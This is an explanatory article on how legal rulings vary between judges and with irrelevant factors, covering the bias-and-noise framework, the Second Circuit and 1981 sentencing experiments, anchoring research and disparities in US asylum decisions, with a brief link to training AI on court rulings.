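# Differences Between Judges and Irrelevant Influences on Legal Rulings

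## What it means for a ruling to depend on the judge, and how it is measured

Inter-judge disparity is the difference in outcomes between judges that remains when their cases are comparable. US asylum courts provide some of the clearest examples. Reuters reporters Mica Rosenberg, Read Levinson and Ryan McNeill described two women from Honduras who had faced gang threats and told immigration courts nearly identical stories. After analysing thousands of decisions, the reporters concluded in their investigation, reposted by Immigration Courtside, that an applicant's chance of staying in the country depended mainly on who the judge was and where the court sat. Judges in the same city can also differ. The Star Tribune described two migrants in courtrooms on the same hallway at Fort Snelling, Minnesota. One had a judge who had approved 60% of asylum cases over five years, by far the highest rate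 among the judges there with available figures.

The outcome of a case may depend on things other than the law and the facts. One is the identity of the judge. Another is an extraneous factor, meaning something that has no legal bearing on a case but changes its outcome, such as the time of day. Large differences between judges are well established, while several famous findings about hunger and heat are disputed or have failed on re-examination, so a reader can reasonably accept that judges differ and still doubt the effects of extraneous factors.

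Irrelevant influences on rulings also matter for legal alignment, which is the design of AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Part of the appeal of legal alignment is that law is a public record of how a society settles its conflicts. But a system that learns from rulings learns law as applied, meaning the outcomes that courts and officials produce, and these may differ from the text of statutes and doctrine. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2018) describes the problem using X for the features of a case that ought to affect the result and W for the features that ought not to. Under equal treatment, knowing W would not help predict a ruling. If in practice it does help, the most accurate model of judges has to include W, and some of its accuracy comes from reproducing improper influences. We need to measure how large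 those influences are to know how serious an objection this is.

### Formalism and realism

Lawyers argued about whether rulings depend on the judge long before they had data. Legal formalism is the view that judges do not make law, that the law has no gaps, and that judges can answer legal questions by legal reasoning alone. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, calls this view Legal Orthodoxy and associates it with the American jurists Christopher Columbus Langdell and Joseph Henry Beale. The legal realists, a loose group of American lawyers and scholars of the 1920s and 1930s, answered that one learns more from what judges do than from the reasons they give. Brian Leiter, in *Toward a Naturalized Jurisprudence* (1997), argues that the realists all shared one descriptive claim, that judges respond primarily to the facts of the case. The saying that justice is what the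 judge ate for breakfast is usually meant to mock them. Some defenders of realism have replied that no realist ever held such a view, but Priel (2020), in *Law Is What the Judge Had for Breakfast*, found references to it in the realists Karl Llewellyn and Jerome Frank, and also in sources from long before realism existed. Priel adds that it may once have been a fairly serious claim, since for much of the nineteenth century people widely believed that health depended on digestion. A disputed study of Israeli parole rulings and meal breaks has since revived the saying.

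Measuring how much rulings depend on the judge is more useful than showing that they do. If strict formalism were true and judges were competent, it would make no difference who heard a case. But nobody has seriously believed that judging is perfectly objective and predictable, as Joshua Fischman points out in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, a working paper that the *American Law and Economics Review* published in 2014.

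### Bias and noise

The book *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, offers a useful vocabulary. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Bias is an average error in one direction, and it can be present even when all judges agree. Kahneman put it more briefly in an interview with Evan Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*: bias is the average of error and noise is its variability. The two combine in a simple formula. Take the error of each judgment, square it, and average the squares over all judgments, and the result is

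mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, so two years of bias add as much error as two years of noise, and a court would improve its accuracy equally by removing either.

A court can have a great deal of bias and no disparity between its judges, or the reverse. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, illustrate this with the US rules that punished crack cocaine differently from the same amount of powder cocaine. If every judge applies those rules, there is no disparity by the paper's definition, because the sentence would be the same whoever imposed it. Someone who thinks the difference in punishment is unjust is objecting to bias.

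Noise itself has parts. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, ask the reader to imagine two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. One judge may be tougher on average, which produces level noise. The two may also rank the ten cases differently, because one is unusually severe with repeat offenders, say, or with anyone who harmed a vulnerable victim. That is pattern noise, and it reflects lasting differences in values and tastes. Finally, each judge has good days and bad days, so the same judge might decide the same case differently next week, and this is occasion noise. Again the quantities add up in squares:

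noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

(Some writers use only the first two terms. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), an article that applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, counts occasion noise as a part of pattern noise. The total is the same.)

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Three judges each sentence the same three defendants, and the entries are years in prison.

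| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Judge B | 2 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Judge C | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Average for the case | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Level noise measures how far the judges' averages are from the overall average of 7 years. Judge A's average is one year above it, Judge B's is equal to it, and Judge C's is one year below. The average of the squared differences is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, so level noise is the square root of 0.67, or about 0.8 years.

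For pattern noise, work out what each judge would have done if harshness were the only thing that set the judges apart. Judge A would then have given 5 years in case 1, the case's average of 4 plus A's usual extra year. A actually gave 7, which leaves 2 years unexplained. The same sum for all nine entries leaves a gap of 2 years, up or down, in six of them and nothing in the other three. The average square is 24 / 9 = 2.67, and pattern noise is about 1.6 years. Add the two squares and noise² is 3.33, or about 1.8 years of noise. (As a check, one can take the variance of the three sentences within each case, which gives 4.67, 0.67 and 4.67, and average those. The answer is 3.33 again.)

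The three judges' average sentences, shown in the right-hand column, are fairly close at 8, 7 and 6 years, but their sentences in a single case can differ much more. The defendant in case 1 gets 2, 3 or 7 years, depending on the judge. In case 2, Judge A gives the lightest sentence, despite being the harshest of the three on average.

Suppose the correct sentences were 3, 6 and 9 years. The judges' average is then one year too high in every case, so bias² is 1 and the mean squared error is 4.33. If the correct sentences were instead 4, 7 and 10 years, the bias would be zero and the noise would be the same. Researchers can therefore measure noise without deciding what the correct sentence is, which is useful because people rarely agree on it.

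To include occasion noise, suppose each entry is the judge's average sentence for that case over many days, and that on any one day the sentence is half a year higher or lower. This adds 0.25 to noise², for a total of 3.58. Detecting occasion noise would require the same judge to decide the same case at least twice without remembering the first decision, and courts don't have judges do this. With only one ruling per judge and case, occasion noise cannot be separated from pattern noise.

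The distinction between bias and noise also determines what pooling judgments can fix. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that averaging twelve independent judgments reduces noise to 0.29 times that of a single judgment (1 divided by the square root of 12), while a bias shared by all twelve does not change. Convening a panel of judges or training a model on many judges' rulings should therefore give steadier answers, but there is no reason to expect either to reduce a prejudice the judges share.

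### Why raw gaps mislead

Researchers almost never have a table like the one above for a real court, because normally one judge decides each case. Anderson and colleagues describe three alternatives. Researchers can send many judges the same simulated file, though this is less realistic. They can find real cases whose records look similar and attribute the remaining variation in outcomes to the judges. Or they can compare judges' whole caseloads, if the court assigns cases at random.

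Matching cases on paper is an imperfect way to compare judges, because two robbers with the same weapon and criminal record may still differ in ways that no database records. A judge who responds to those differences is doing the job properly. The researcher also has to decide which features make two cases similar, which is often the point in dispute.

Comparing judges' averages without matching similar cases or randomly assigning cases is even less reliable. If one judge grants 30% of asylum claims and another grants 50%, but only the first works at a detention centre, their applicants may differ in nationality, evidence and whether they have a lawyer. Those differences might account for the whole 20-point gap.

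Random assignment deals with this problem. Courts allocate cases to judges by lot or rotation, so that the judges' caseloads are alike on average in every respect, including those nobody recorded. In the federal courts that Anderson and colleagues studied, some clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards, sometimes after shuffling it in the dark or sealing the cards with wax to prevent tampering. Others pulled envelopes from a spinning hopper. Many districts switched to software in the 1990s.

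Researchers can test whether the lottery works. If it does, each judge in an office should have about the same share of drug, fraud and violent cases, apart from luck. Anderson and colleagues checked this in six-month periods from 1981 to 1993, and also interviewed court clerks. They dropped any office whose mix of offences differed between judges by more than luck could plausibly explain. Among offices with enough active judges, four were non-random according to the interviews. The statistical check removed all four and 19 others, leaving 26. This filter is fairly strict, but it can only detect a faulty lottery if the fault changes which types of offence each judge gets.

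Even when the lottery is sound, it makes caseloads alike only among the judges who take part in it, usually those of one office in one period. Applicants in one city may have different cases from applicants in another, so the "where" in the Reuters finding is much harder to attribute to judges than the "who".

The other caution is that the lottery makes judges' complete caseloads comparable, and dropping some cases can make them differ. Clerks assign all cases by lottery, not only those that end in conviction, so Anderson and colleagues kept defendants who were acquitted or had their cases dismissed and recorded their sentences as zero months. Fischman found a subtler form of the problem in asylum data. Applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim when assigned a judge who seldom granted asylum. Dropping those claims, as many studies do, would have removed more cases from the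 strict judges than from the lenient ones, and the remaining caseloads would no longer have been comparable.

Then there is luck, which creates gaps between judges even when the caseloads are perfectly comparable on average. Take 20 judges, every one of whom would grant exactly 40% of claims in the long run, and give each of them 100 cases. The standard deviation of their observed grant rates (roughly, how far a typical judge lands from the average) will be about

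√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. Among 20 judges, the highest and lowest rates will typically be about 18 points apart. A newspaper could print a league table that ran from 31% to 49% and there would be nothing behind it. With 25 cases per judge the expected range is about 37 points. With 1,000 it falls to about 6.

Researchers can subtract this chance variation because it, too, adds up in squares:

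observed variance = true variance between judges + chance variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so in this example the chance variance is about 24. If the observed rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance would be 100. Subtracting 24 leaves 76, which corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 8.7 points, so most of the disparity would be real. If the observed standard deviation were 5 points, subtracting would leave 25 − 24 = 1, and the judges would be nearly indistinguishable.

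Anderson and colleagues explain that luck in which cases judges draw pushes the average gap between them upwards rather than cancelling out, because a gap between two judges can never come out below zero. Suppose two judges differ slightly, and the harsher one happens to draw the milder cases. The researcher, who cannot see this, will label the other judge as the harsh one and still record a positive gap.

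Chance can substantially inflate measured disparity. The raw index of disparity for 1986–87 (the expected gap between two judges' average sentences, divided by twice the average for the office) was 0.154. In a simulation where judges did not differ, with each given a random draw of the office's actual sentences, the index was still 0.122. That is a worst case, since it assumes there was no real disparity. Under the opposite assumption, that every judge's observed average was the true one, chance added only 0.038. The paper's preferred method gives a correction between the two. It treats each judge's true average as a draw from a distribution and estimates the width of that distribution directly from all the cases, so a judge's distance from the office average is attributed partly to a real difference and partly to chance. This gave figures about 0.07 below the raw ones. Real differences between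 judges remained after the correction, but they were a good deal smaller than the raw index suggested.

### How often two judges would disagree

Now suppose two judges have matching caseloads, and the samples are so large that luck no longer matters. One judge grants 30% of claims and the other grants 50%. How many cases would have ended differently if the other judge had heard them?

If one judge grants 30% of cases and another grants 50%, they could disagree in anywhere from 20% to 80% of cases. Suppose both judges decide the same 100 cases. If the more lenient judge grants all 30 cases that the stricter judge grants, plus 20 more, they disagree only in those 20. If there is no case that both would grant, they disagree in 30 + 50 = 80 cases and agree only in the 20 that both would deny.

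Fischman gives the general rule. If the two judges' grant rates are p and q, then

- the smallest possible rate of disagreement is the difference between p and q;
- the largest possible is p + q, or 2 − p − q if that is smaller.

(The second expression takes over when the judges grant so often that their grants have to overlap. It is the sum of their denial rates.)

Two judges who each grant 50% of cases may agree in every case, disagree in every case, or both decide by coin toss and disagree about half the time. A table of grant rates would show no difference between the judges in any of these situations. Comparing rates therefore detects level noise but can miss almost any amount of pattern noise.

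Fischman tests the rule on two judges whose votes in the same cases are public. In the US Supreme Court's terms from 2000 to 2009, by one standard coding, Justice Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates alone imply that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, so the minimum was fairly close for this pair. But in 4% of cases Thomas voted in the liberal direction and Ginsburg in the conservative direction, which could not happen if they differed only in how liberal they were.

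The true figure equals the minimum if one judge is at least as generous as the other in every case. That seems plausible for a narrow class of similar claims, where judges mostly agree on which are strong and differ over where to draw the line. It is less plausible for a mixed caseload, because a judge who is sceptical of ordinary discrimination suits may be the most sympathetic to a suit for reverse discrimination.

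Judges may agree on what makes a case strong and still not rank the cases they rule on in the same order. This can happen if the parties settle the obvious cases before they know who the judge will be, because the cases that remain are close calls.

The economist Norris gives another reason for doubt by separating a judge's leniency from a judge's consistency. In his model, each judge perceives the strength of a case with some error and approves the claim if it appears to clear that judge's own threshold. A judge with a lower threshold is more lenient, and one who makes larger errors is less consistent. Two judges with the same threshold and equally large errors will grant claims at the same rate but still disagree on many cases near the threshold.

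For a whole court, the equivalent figure is the chance that two randomly chosen judges would disagree about a randomly chosen case. In Fischman's example of an imaginary court of seven judges with grant rates of 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60%, this chance is between 21% and 50.5%. For one group of asylum claims in New York, he puts it between about a quarter and a half. Researchers can sometimes narrow the range by splitting the cases by type, or by finding some cases that several judges have decided independently.

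Where they cannot, reforms are hard to judge. The ranges before and after a reform will usually overlap, and when they do, grant rates alone cannot show whether judges agree more often than before.

A difference between two judges' rates does not show which judge is right. If one judge grants 30% of claims and another grants 50%, the stricter judge may be rejecting good claims, the more lenient one may be accepting bad ones, or both may well be making mistakes in different cases. Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right either. Fischman gives the example of a court whose two judges decide every case in the same wrong way. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, disagreement on the court rises even though the share of wrong decisions falls.

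Grant rates can rule out certain combinations of views. In the example of the seven judges, someone who believes, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin did, that every case has one right answer must accept that at least 12.9% of this court's rulings are wrong. That minimum applies if the correct grant rate is 30%, the rate of the middle judge, and any other correct rate makes it higher. Someone who believes that none of the judges ever errs must accept that the law leaves at least 50% of the cases open, because the judges with the lowest and highest rates, 10% and 60%, would reach different results in at least that many. One can also hold a view in between, with some open cases and some errors. The grant rates limit how few errors there can be for a given share of open cases, but they don't show which view is right.

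To go further, one needs a view about what the law requires. A common suggestion is to treat an answer as correct when all or nearly all judges would give it. Some theories of law make this nearly true by definition, because they hold that law is whatever the legal community accepts. The suggestion also assumes that judges share no bias, and Fischman notes that most judges could be wrong where the law is out of date or the legal system is unjust.

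## Experiments that give many judges the same case

The most direct way to compare judges is to send them all the same case file and ask each to sentence the defendant as though the case were real. Because the case is identical, any difference between two sentences comes from the judge or from the occasion, such as the judge's mood that afternoon. The answers also show exactly how often judges disagree, which grant rates cannot. However, judges may not treat a pretend case as they would a real one, because nobody will go to prison.

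### The Second Circuit study

In 1974, all 43 active federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, tried such an experiment on themselves, along with seven senior judges. Partridge and Eldridge, of the Federal Judicial Center, analysed the results in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974).

Over six weeks the judges received up to 30 presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the offence and the offender's background. Twenty were real reports from the circuit's files, with names, places and dates changed. The other ten came in two versions, to test whether particular details mattered. No judge received the file of a defendant they had actually sentenced. Almost all the judges responded, and each passed about as many sentences as in half a year of normal work.

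These are the sentences in four of the twenty real cases:

| Case | Harshest | Median | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion and tax offences | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years in prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Illegal entry to the US | 3 years in prison | 3 months in prison, 21 months' unsupervised probation | Suspended sentence on condition of leaving the country |
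| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

These ranges reflect disagreement among many judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In the bank robbery case, 12 of the 48 judges whose sentences counted gave 15 years or more, 16 gave exactly 10 years, and 7 gave 5 years. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. Excluding the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case still leaves that disagreement in 12 cases.

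The differences in time served would have been smaller, because a parole board could release prisoners early. In the extortion case, the earliest possible release dates ranged from one year to six years and eight months. But parole cannot help someone who goes to prison when another judge would have given probation.

Partridge and Eldridge examined whether the judges' districts or length of service explained their disagreement. Judges in the Eastern District of New York were probably somewhat harsher than the rest, but differences within districts were much larger than differences between them. The 32 judges appointed by August 1968 disagreed among themselves about as much as the 18 newer ones.

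Partridge and Eldridge could not divide the judges into harsh and lenient ones either. They took the 13 cases with the most usable sentences, ranked the judges in each from 1 (harshest) to 50 (most lenient), and averaged each judge's ranks. Of the 50 judges, 29 had averages within three places of the midpoint, 25.5. Yet 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in at least one other. One judge with an average of 27 gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Only three of the 50 judges ranked consistently towards one end.

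If each judge's rank in each case were random, about 27 of the 50 average ranks would fall within three places of the middle, close to the actual 29. But chance could not plausibly explain the results of the harshest judge, who averaged 5.4 and never ranked much below 11th. So there was some level noise, but for most pairs of judges, knowing who was harsher in one case would help little in guessing who would be harsher in the next.

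Partridge and Eldridge point out that each judge may have had a coherent approach to sentencing that was more complicated than "harsh" or "soft". That would make the disagreement pattern noise. But each judge saw each file only once, so changing moods could also explain the disagreement.

### 208 judges and 16 invented cases

A later national survey offers better evidence of lasting differences. In autumn 1979 interviewers visited 264 federal judges at their courts. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) analysed the sentences that 208 of these judges gave in 16 invented cases, to provide evidence for the federal sentencing guidelines that Congress was then considering.

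Each card gave seven facts about a case: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, the amount of money, whether the offender had pleaded guilty or gone to trial, and whether a robber had used a weapon or a fraudster belonged to a criminal organisation. Clancy and colleagues used only extreme values. For example, the amount was either under $1,000 or over $100,000. The interviewers asked how long the offender should actually serve, which avoided the complication of parole.

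The average sentence was seven years. Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, reports that the sentences two randomly chosen judges gave in the same case differed on average by more than 3.5 years, about half the average sentence.

Clancy and colleagues divided the variance in prison terms into three parts. Differences between the cases accounted for 45%, and differences in the judges' overall harshness for 21%. The remaining 34% came largely from judges responding differently to particular features of a case.

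Their published figures also make it possible to express the noise in years. For each source of variation they give a mean square, which is a kind of average squared difference. It is 116 for the judges' overall harshness and 12 for what remains after allowing for both the judge and the case. Each judge's average comes from 16 sentences, so the 116 is made up of 16 times the squared level noise, plus the remaining variation:

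116 = 16 × level noise² + 12

Level noise² is therefore 6.5, and level noise is about 2.5 years. The remaining variation is the square root of 12, or about 3.5 years, and it combines pattern noise with occasion noise. Adding the two squares gives 18.5, so the total noise is about 4.3 years. (If the sentences followed a bell curve, two judges would then differ by almost five years on average, which is a good deal more than 3.5. Squaring gives extra weight to the cases with the widest spread, and this may explain part of the mismatch.)

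The 3.5 years already include any occasion noise, because a judge's only answer reflects how that judge felt on the day. Clancy and colleagues thought instead that their figures probably understated disparity, because they had not tested whether the same judge would give a different sentence at another time.

The design of the cards gives some idea of how much of the 3.5 years was lasting disagreement. Eight of the 16 cases were robberies, so a judge who was unusually hard on robbers had eight chances to show it. The 16 cases allow 15 independent comparisons, so if the whole 34% were random scatter, disagreement about each fact would account for about 2.3% of all the variance in prison terms. Disagreement about the type of crime accounted for 11.7%, about five times that, and disagreement about the offender's record for 4.8%, about twice. The amount of money, the offender's age and role,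 and the guilty plea each accounted for 2.3% or less. The judges therefore seem to have had settled disagreements about how robbery compares with fraud and how much a criminal record should count. Much of the rest could be occasion noise.

The judges also disagreed about the purpose of punishment. The interviewers asked each judge for the main purpose of four of their sentences, and a majority chose the same purpose in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender from committing more crimes tended to give the longest terms, and those who wanted rehabilitation the shortest. They named the purpose after choosing the sentence, though, so some may have been rationalising. Judges who called themselves liberal gave shorter terms on average, and Southern judges gave longer ones.

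### Irrelevant numbers

To isolate the effect of the occasion, researchers can change something irrelevant for a random group of judges and compare their sentences with those of the other judges. With enough judges in each group, their lasting differences roughly cancel out, so any remaining difference between the groups' sentences is the effect of the change.

The best-known of these experiments concern anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the person has just considered. In the classic demonstration, Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then asked for a best estimate. People who had seen 65 gave higher estimates.

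*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested the same thing on lawyers in Germany, and *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the procedure. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then passed sentence. Those who had seen the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

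In the next experiment, the participants rolled dice to produce the number themselves, so that they would believe it was random. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. The participants wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. Although 79% said the number was irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled nine still gave longer sentences. The participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, not established judges. But Englich reports that across the research team's experiments, experienced judges were no less susceptible than junior lawyers, only more certain of their answers.

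In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an earlier experiment in which judges considered a demand for either 12 or 34 months from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The judges who heard the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, a little over a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

Evidence for anchoring in general is strong. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), covers 2,601 results from many fields. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about 80% of people who saw a high number would give an answer above the average for those who saw a low one. The effect remains large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals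 to print positive results. But it varies a great deal between studies, and it is weaker or absent when people see a number without comparing it to anything.

In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a separate meta-analysis of legal decisions, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) warn that anchors may make rulings biased or erratic. They also found signs that the strength of the effect depends on several factors, which lawmakers might use to limit it.

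In related work, Mussweiler and Englich reported that numbers could act as anchors even when people saw them only subliminally. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* records that Röseler and colleagues (2021) made two close, preregistered attempts to replicate this result with large samples and found no effect in either. The subliminal research did not involve sentencing. In the dice experiment, participants consciously compared the number with the right sentence, which is the procedure with the strongest support.

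The Second Circuit study includes an older test of anchoring. In one case file, half the judges saw a recommendation of three years in prison, signed by a fictitious chief probation officer, and the other half saw no recommendation. Partridge and Eldridge found no significant difference between the groups. This is weak evidence against anchoring. Three years was the median sentence in both groups, so the recommendation could hardly have moved the typical sentence up or down. It could have pulled the sentences closer together, but with about 25 judges in each group, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

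Although judges don't roll dice before sentencing real defendants, Englich argues that more realistic irrelevant numbers have a similar effect. In one experiment, a journalist asked some judges whether the sentence would be above or below one year, and others whether it would be above or below three. In another, a spectator shouted either for five years in jail or for the defendant's release.

Still, the number that matters most in practice is the prosecutor's real demand, which isn't extraneous in the same sense. A prosecutor knows the case, so a high demand is some evidence that the crime was serious. Englich also cites studies of court files in which longer sentences followed higher demands, but those studies prove little by themselves because prosecutors presumably ask for more in worse cases. The experiments show that a demand can influence a judge even when it contains no information.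 That influence adds noise if demands vary arbitrarily between prosecutors, and bias if prosecutors generally ask for too much.

### How well paper cases represent real ones

Partridge and Eldridge worried most about the sentences having no real consequences. They assumed that the judges had taken less care than in court, and a few of the sentences were not lawful. A judge inclined to be tough may also find it easier to be tough when no family will suffer. Partridge and Eldridge reasoned that carelessness would matter least with familiar crimes, so they looked separately at eight cases involving offences that nearly all the judges dealt with regularly. Sentences in those cases varied about as much, even when they left out judges with less than about five years on the bench.

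Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, collected the sentences that 232 judicial candidates chose for the same defendant in a Polish exam. The candidates had a court file of more than 100 pages and 390 minutes to choose a sentence and justify it, and their careers depended partly on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such large differences under those conditions. The candidates were new to the job and may not yet have learned what their colleagues usually do, but experience did not make the Second Circuit judges' sentences any more alike.

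Files also leave out the hearing. Partridge and Eldridge argue that meeting the defendant would change individual sentences without narrowing the range. A defendant who made a good impression might get a lighter sentence from every judge, or might win over some judges and annoy others. That is plausible, but they had no data on it. Lawyers' arguments could well narrow the range, since the anchoring results suggest that judges who hear the same demand will move towards the same number. In the Eastern District of New York, judges also normally consulted two colleagues before passing sentence, a step the experiment left out, so real sentences there were probably closer together than the experimental ones.

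Partridge and Eldridge concluded that another simplification probably had the opposite effect, making disparity look somewhat smaller than it was. All the judges in the experiment read the same probation officer's account, whereas in real life different officers may describe similar crimes differently.

The cards in the 1981 survey left out much more. Clancy and colleagues accept that more information might have reduced some of the disagreement, and they treat their figures as rough indicators. They defend their approach by citing earlier research in which judges and parole officials relied on only about five facts or groups of facts. They also compared their results with real sentences for bank robbery, and in both, the offender's record had the most influence on the prison term, followed by age, role in the crime and guilty plea.

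That comparison suggests that judges weigh the facts on a card much as they do in court. It does not show that they disagree as much in court, and real caseloads suggest that they may disagree less. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17% in 1986–87. In the 1981 survey, level noise of 2.5 years would mean that two judges' average sentences differed by about 2.8 years, or 40% of the overall average. Part of the gap between 17% and 40% must arise because Anderson and colleagues compared judges who shared an office, while the survey covered the whole country. Even so, the survey's figures in years may not apply to ordinary courts.

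In the Second Circuit study, the organisers looked for ordinary cases rather than hard ones. They started from 20 categories of crime that together covered 73% of the defendants sentenced in the circuit the year before, and asked chief probation officers for files that would not strike a judge as unusual. Apart from three types of white-collar crime, which they added out of special interest, they did not pick cases for the disagreement they might cause. The 20 cases were not a random sample, however, so the result does not mean that judges would disagree about prison in 80% of all cases.

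The choice of cases directly affected the percentages in the 1981 survey. Clancy and colleagues made their cards as different as they could, which increased the share of the variance that came from the cases. If the 16 crimes had been more similar, the same judges could have disagreed by just as many years, and their disagreements would then have made up a larger share of the total variance.

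## Asylum decisions in US immigration courts

US immigration courts provide what the paper experiments lacked: real cases with serious consequences, and records of hundreds of thousands of decisions.

### The legal test and the judges who apply it

To qualify for asylum, someone already in the United States must have suffered persecution, or have a well-founded fear of it, because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The law bars some people altogether, and applicants must normally file within a year of arriving. Someone who meets all these conditions still has no right to asylum, because the judge then has discretion over whether to grant it. GAO's *Variation Exists in Outcomes of Applications Across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2016) sets out these rules. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies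 for Congress.)

The test for asylum gives judges considerable discretion. Applicants often have no documents to support their accounts, so the judge has to decide whether to believe them and may count even an inconsistency about a minor detail against them. If the testimony is credible, one judge may accept it as sufficient while another lawfully asks for corroborating evidence.

Judges also disagree about what counts as a particular social group. Bookey and Henderson (2025) describe two Guatemalan women who had fled violent former partners and applied for asylum in San Francisco. Their lawyers presented similar evidence and legal arguments, and the two judges cited the same precedent. One judge accepted "Guatemalan women" as a particular social group and granted asylum. The other found the group too loosely defined and denied asylum. Bookey and Henderson work for a centre that helps applicants'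 lawyers, and its collection of cases is not a representative sample. Official data contain nothing comparable, because the government doesn't record what harm an applicant feared or why a judge refused the claim.

The Attorney General appoints immigration judges, who are lawyers employed by the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Justice Department. They therefore lack the independence of the federal judges in the Second Circuit study. The Attorney General can also overrule the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose precedents bind immigration judges. How freely the executive can dismiss judges is disputed. According to Raw Story's *Trump's DOJ dealt a stinging blow as judge rejects 'sweeping' power claim* (2026), a federal court in Washington on 1 December 2026 rejected the department's argument that it can fire certain judges at will.

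Cases reach these judges in two ways. In an affirmative case, the applicant first applies to an asylum officer at the Department of Homeland Security. If the officer does not grant asylum and the applicant has no lawful status, the case goes to an immigration judge, who considers it afresh. In a defensive case, the government is already trying to deport the applicant, who asks for asylum as a defence.

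The applicant's address determines which court hears the case. Within the court, an automated system normally assigns new cases to judges to share out the work, regardless of the strength of the claims. But a case that returns to the court usually goes back to its first judge, administrators can correct uneven workloads by hand, and some judges specialise in cases involving children or detained people. Assignment is therefore only roughly random, and EOIR's assurances about it do not prove that it is random, just as the court clerks' assurances did not in the study by Anderson and colleagues.

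### Judges in one courthouse

The best-known study is *Refugee Roulette*, by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007). They analysed decisions at four levels, from asylum officers to federal appeals courts. For the immigration courts, they concentrated on applicants from 15 countries whose citizens won asylum fairly often, using 78,459 decisions made in the busier courts from January 2000 to August 2004. They excluded detained applicants as far as the records allowed.

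The study compared judges in the same court hearing applicants of the same nationality, to make their caseloads more alike. The table shows one nationality for each of the four largest courts and leaves out judges with fewer than 50 cases involving that nationality.

| Court and applicants | Court's average grant rate | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 30% | 5% | 88% |
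| New York, Albanians | 67% | 5% | 96% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 36% | 9% | 81% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 52% | 3% | 84% |

The two New York judges worked in the same suite of offices.

Chance cannot explain gaps of this size. The two Los Angeles judges heard 117 and 118 Chinese applicants, and with that many cases, chance would typically move a judge's grant rate only about 4 points from the court's average. If their applicants were similar, Fischman's rule implies that the two judges would have reached different results in 72% to 90% of cases. For the two Miami judges, the range is 83% to 93%. These ranges are fairly narrow because the judges' grant rates are so far apart.

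Those are the most extreme judges, so Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also counted outliers, which they defined as judges whose grant rate was more than 50% above or below their court's average. If the average was 52%, an outlier granted asylum in fewer than 26% or more than 78% of cases. Across all 15 nationalities, 24 of about 74 judges in Los Angeles, Miami and New York were outliers. San Francisco had 3 outliers among 18 judges, and Baltimore and Orlando, with 4 judges each, had none.

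This measure makes strict courts look less consistent than generous ones. A judge who grants 23% of claims is an outlier where the average is 15%. But where the average is 67%, a judge would have to grant more than 100% of claims to be an outlier on the generous side, so the New York judge who granted 96% of Albanian claims did not count as one. The same problem affects the study's comparison of regional asylum offices. Among officers with enough Chinese applicants, about 60% were outliers in a region with an average grant rate of 15%, compared with about 7% in a region with an average of 72%. The measure must have produced some of that difference, but not all of it, since individual officers in the stricter region granted anywhere from 0% to 68% of Chinese claims.

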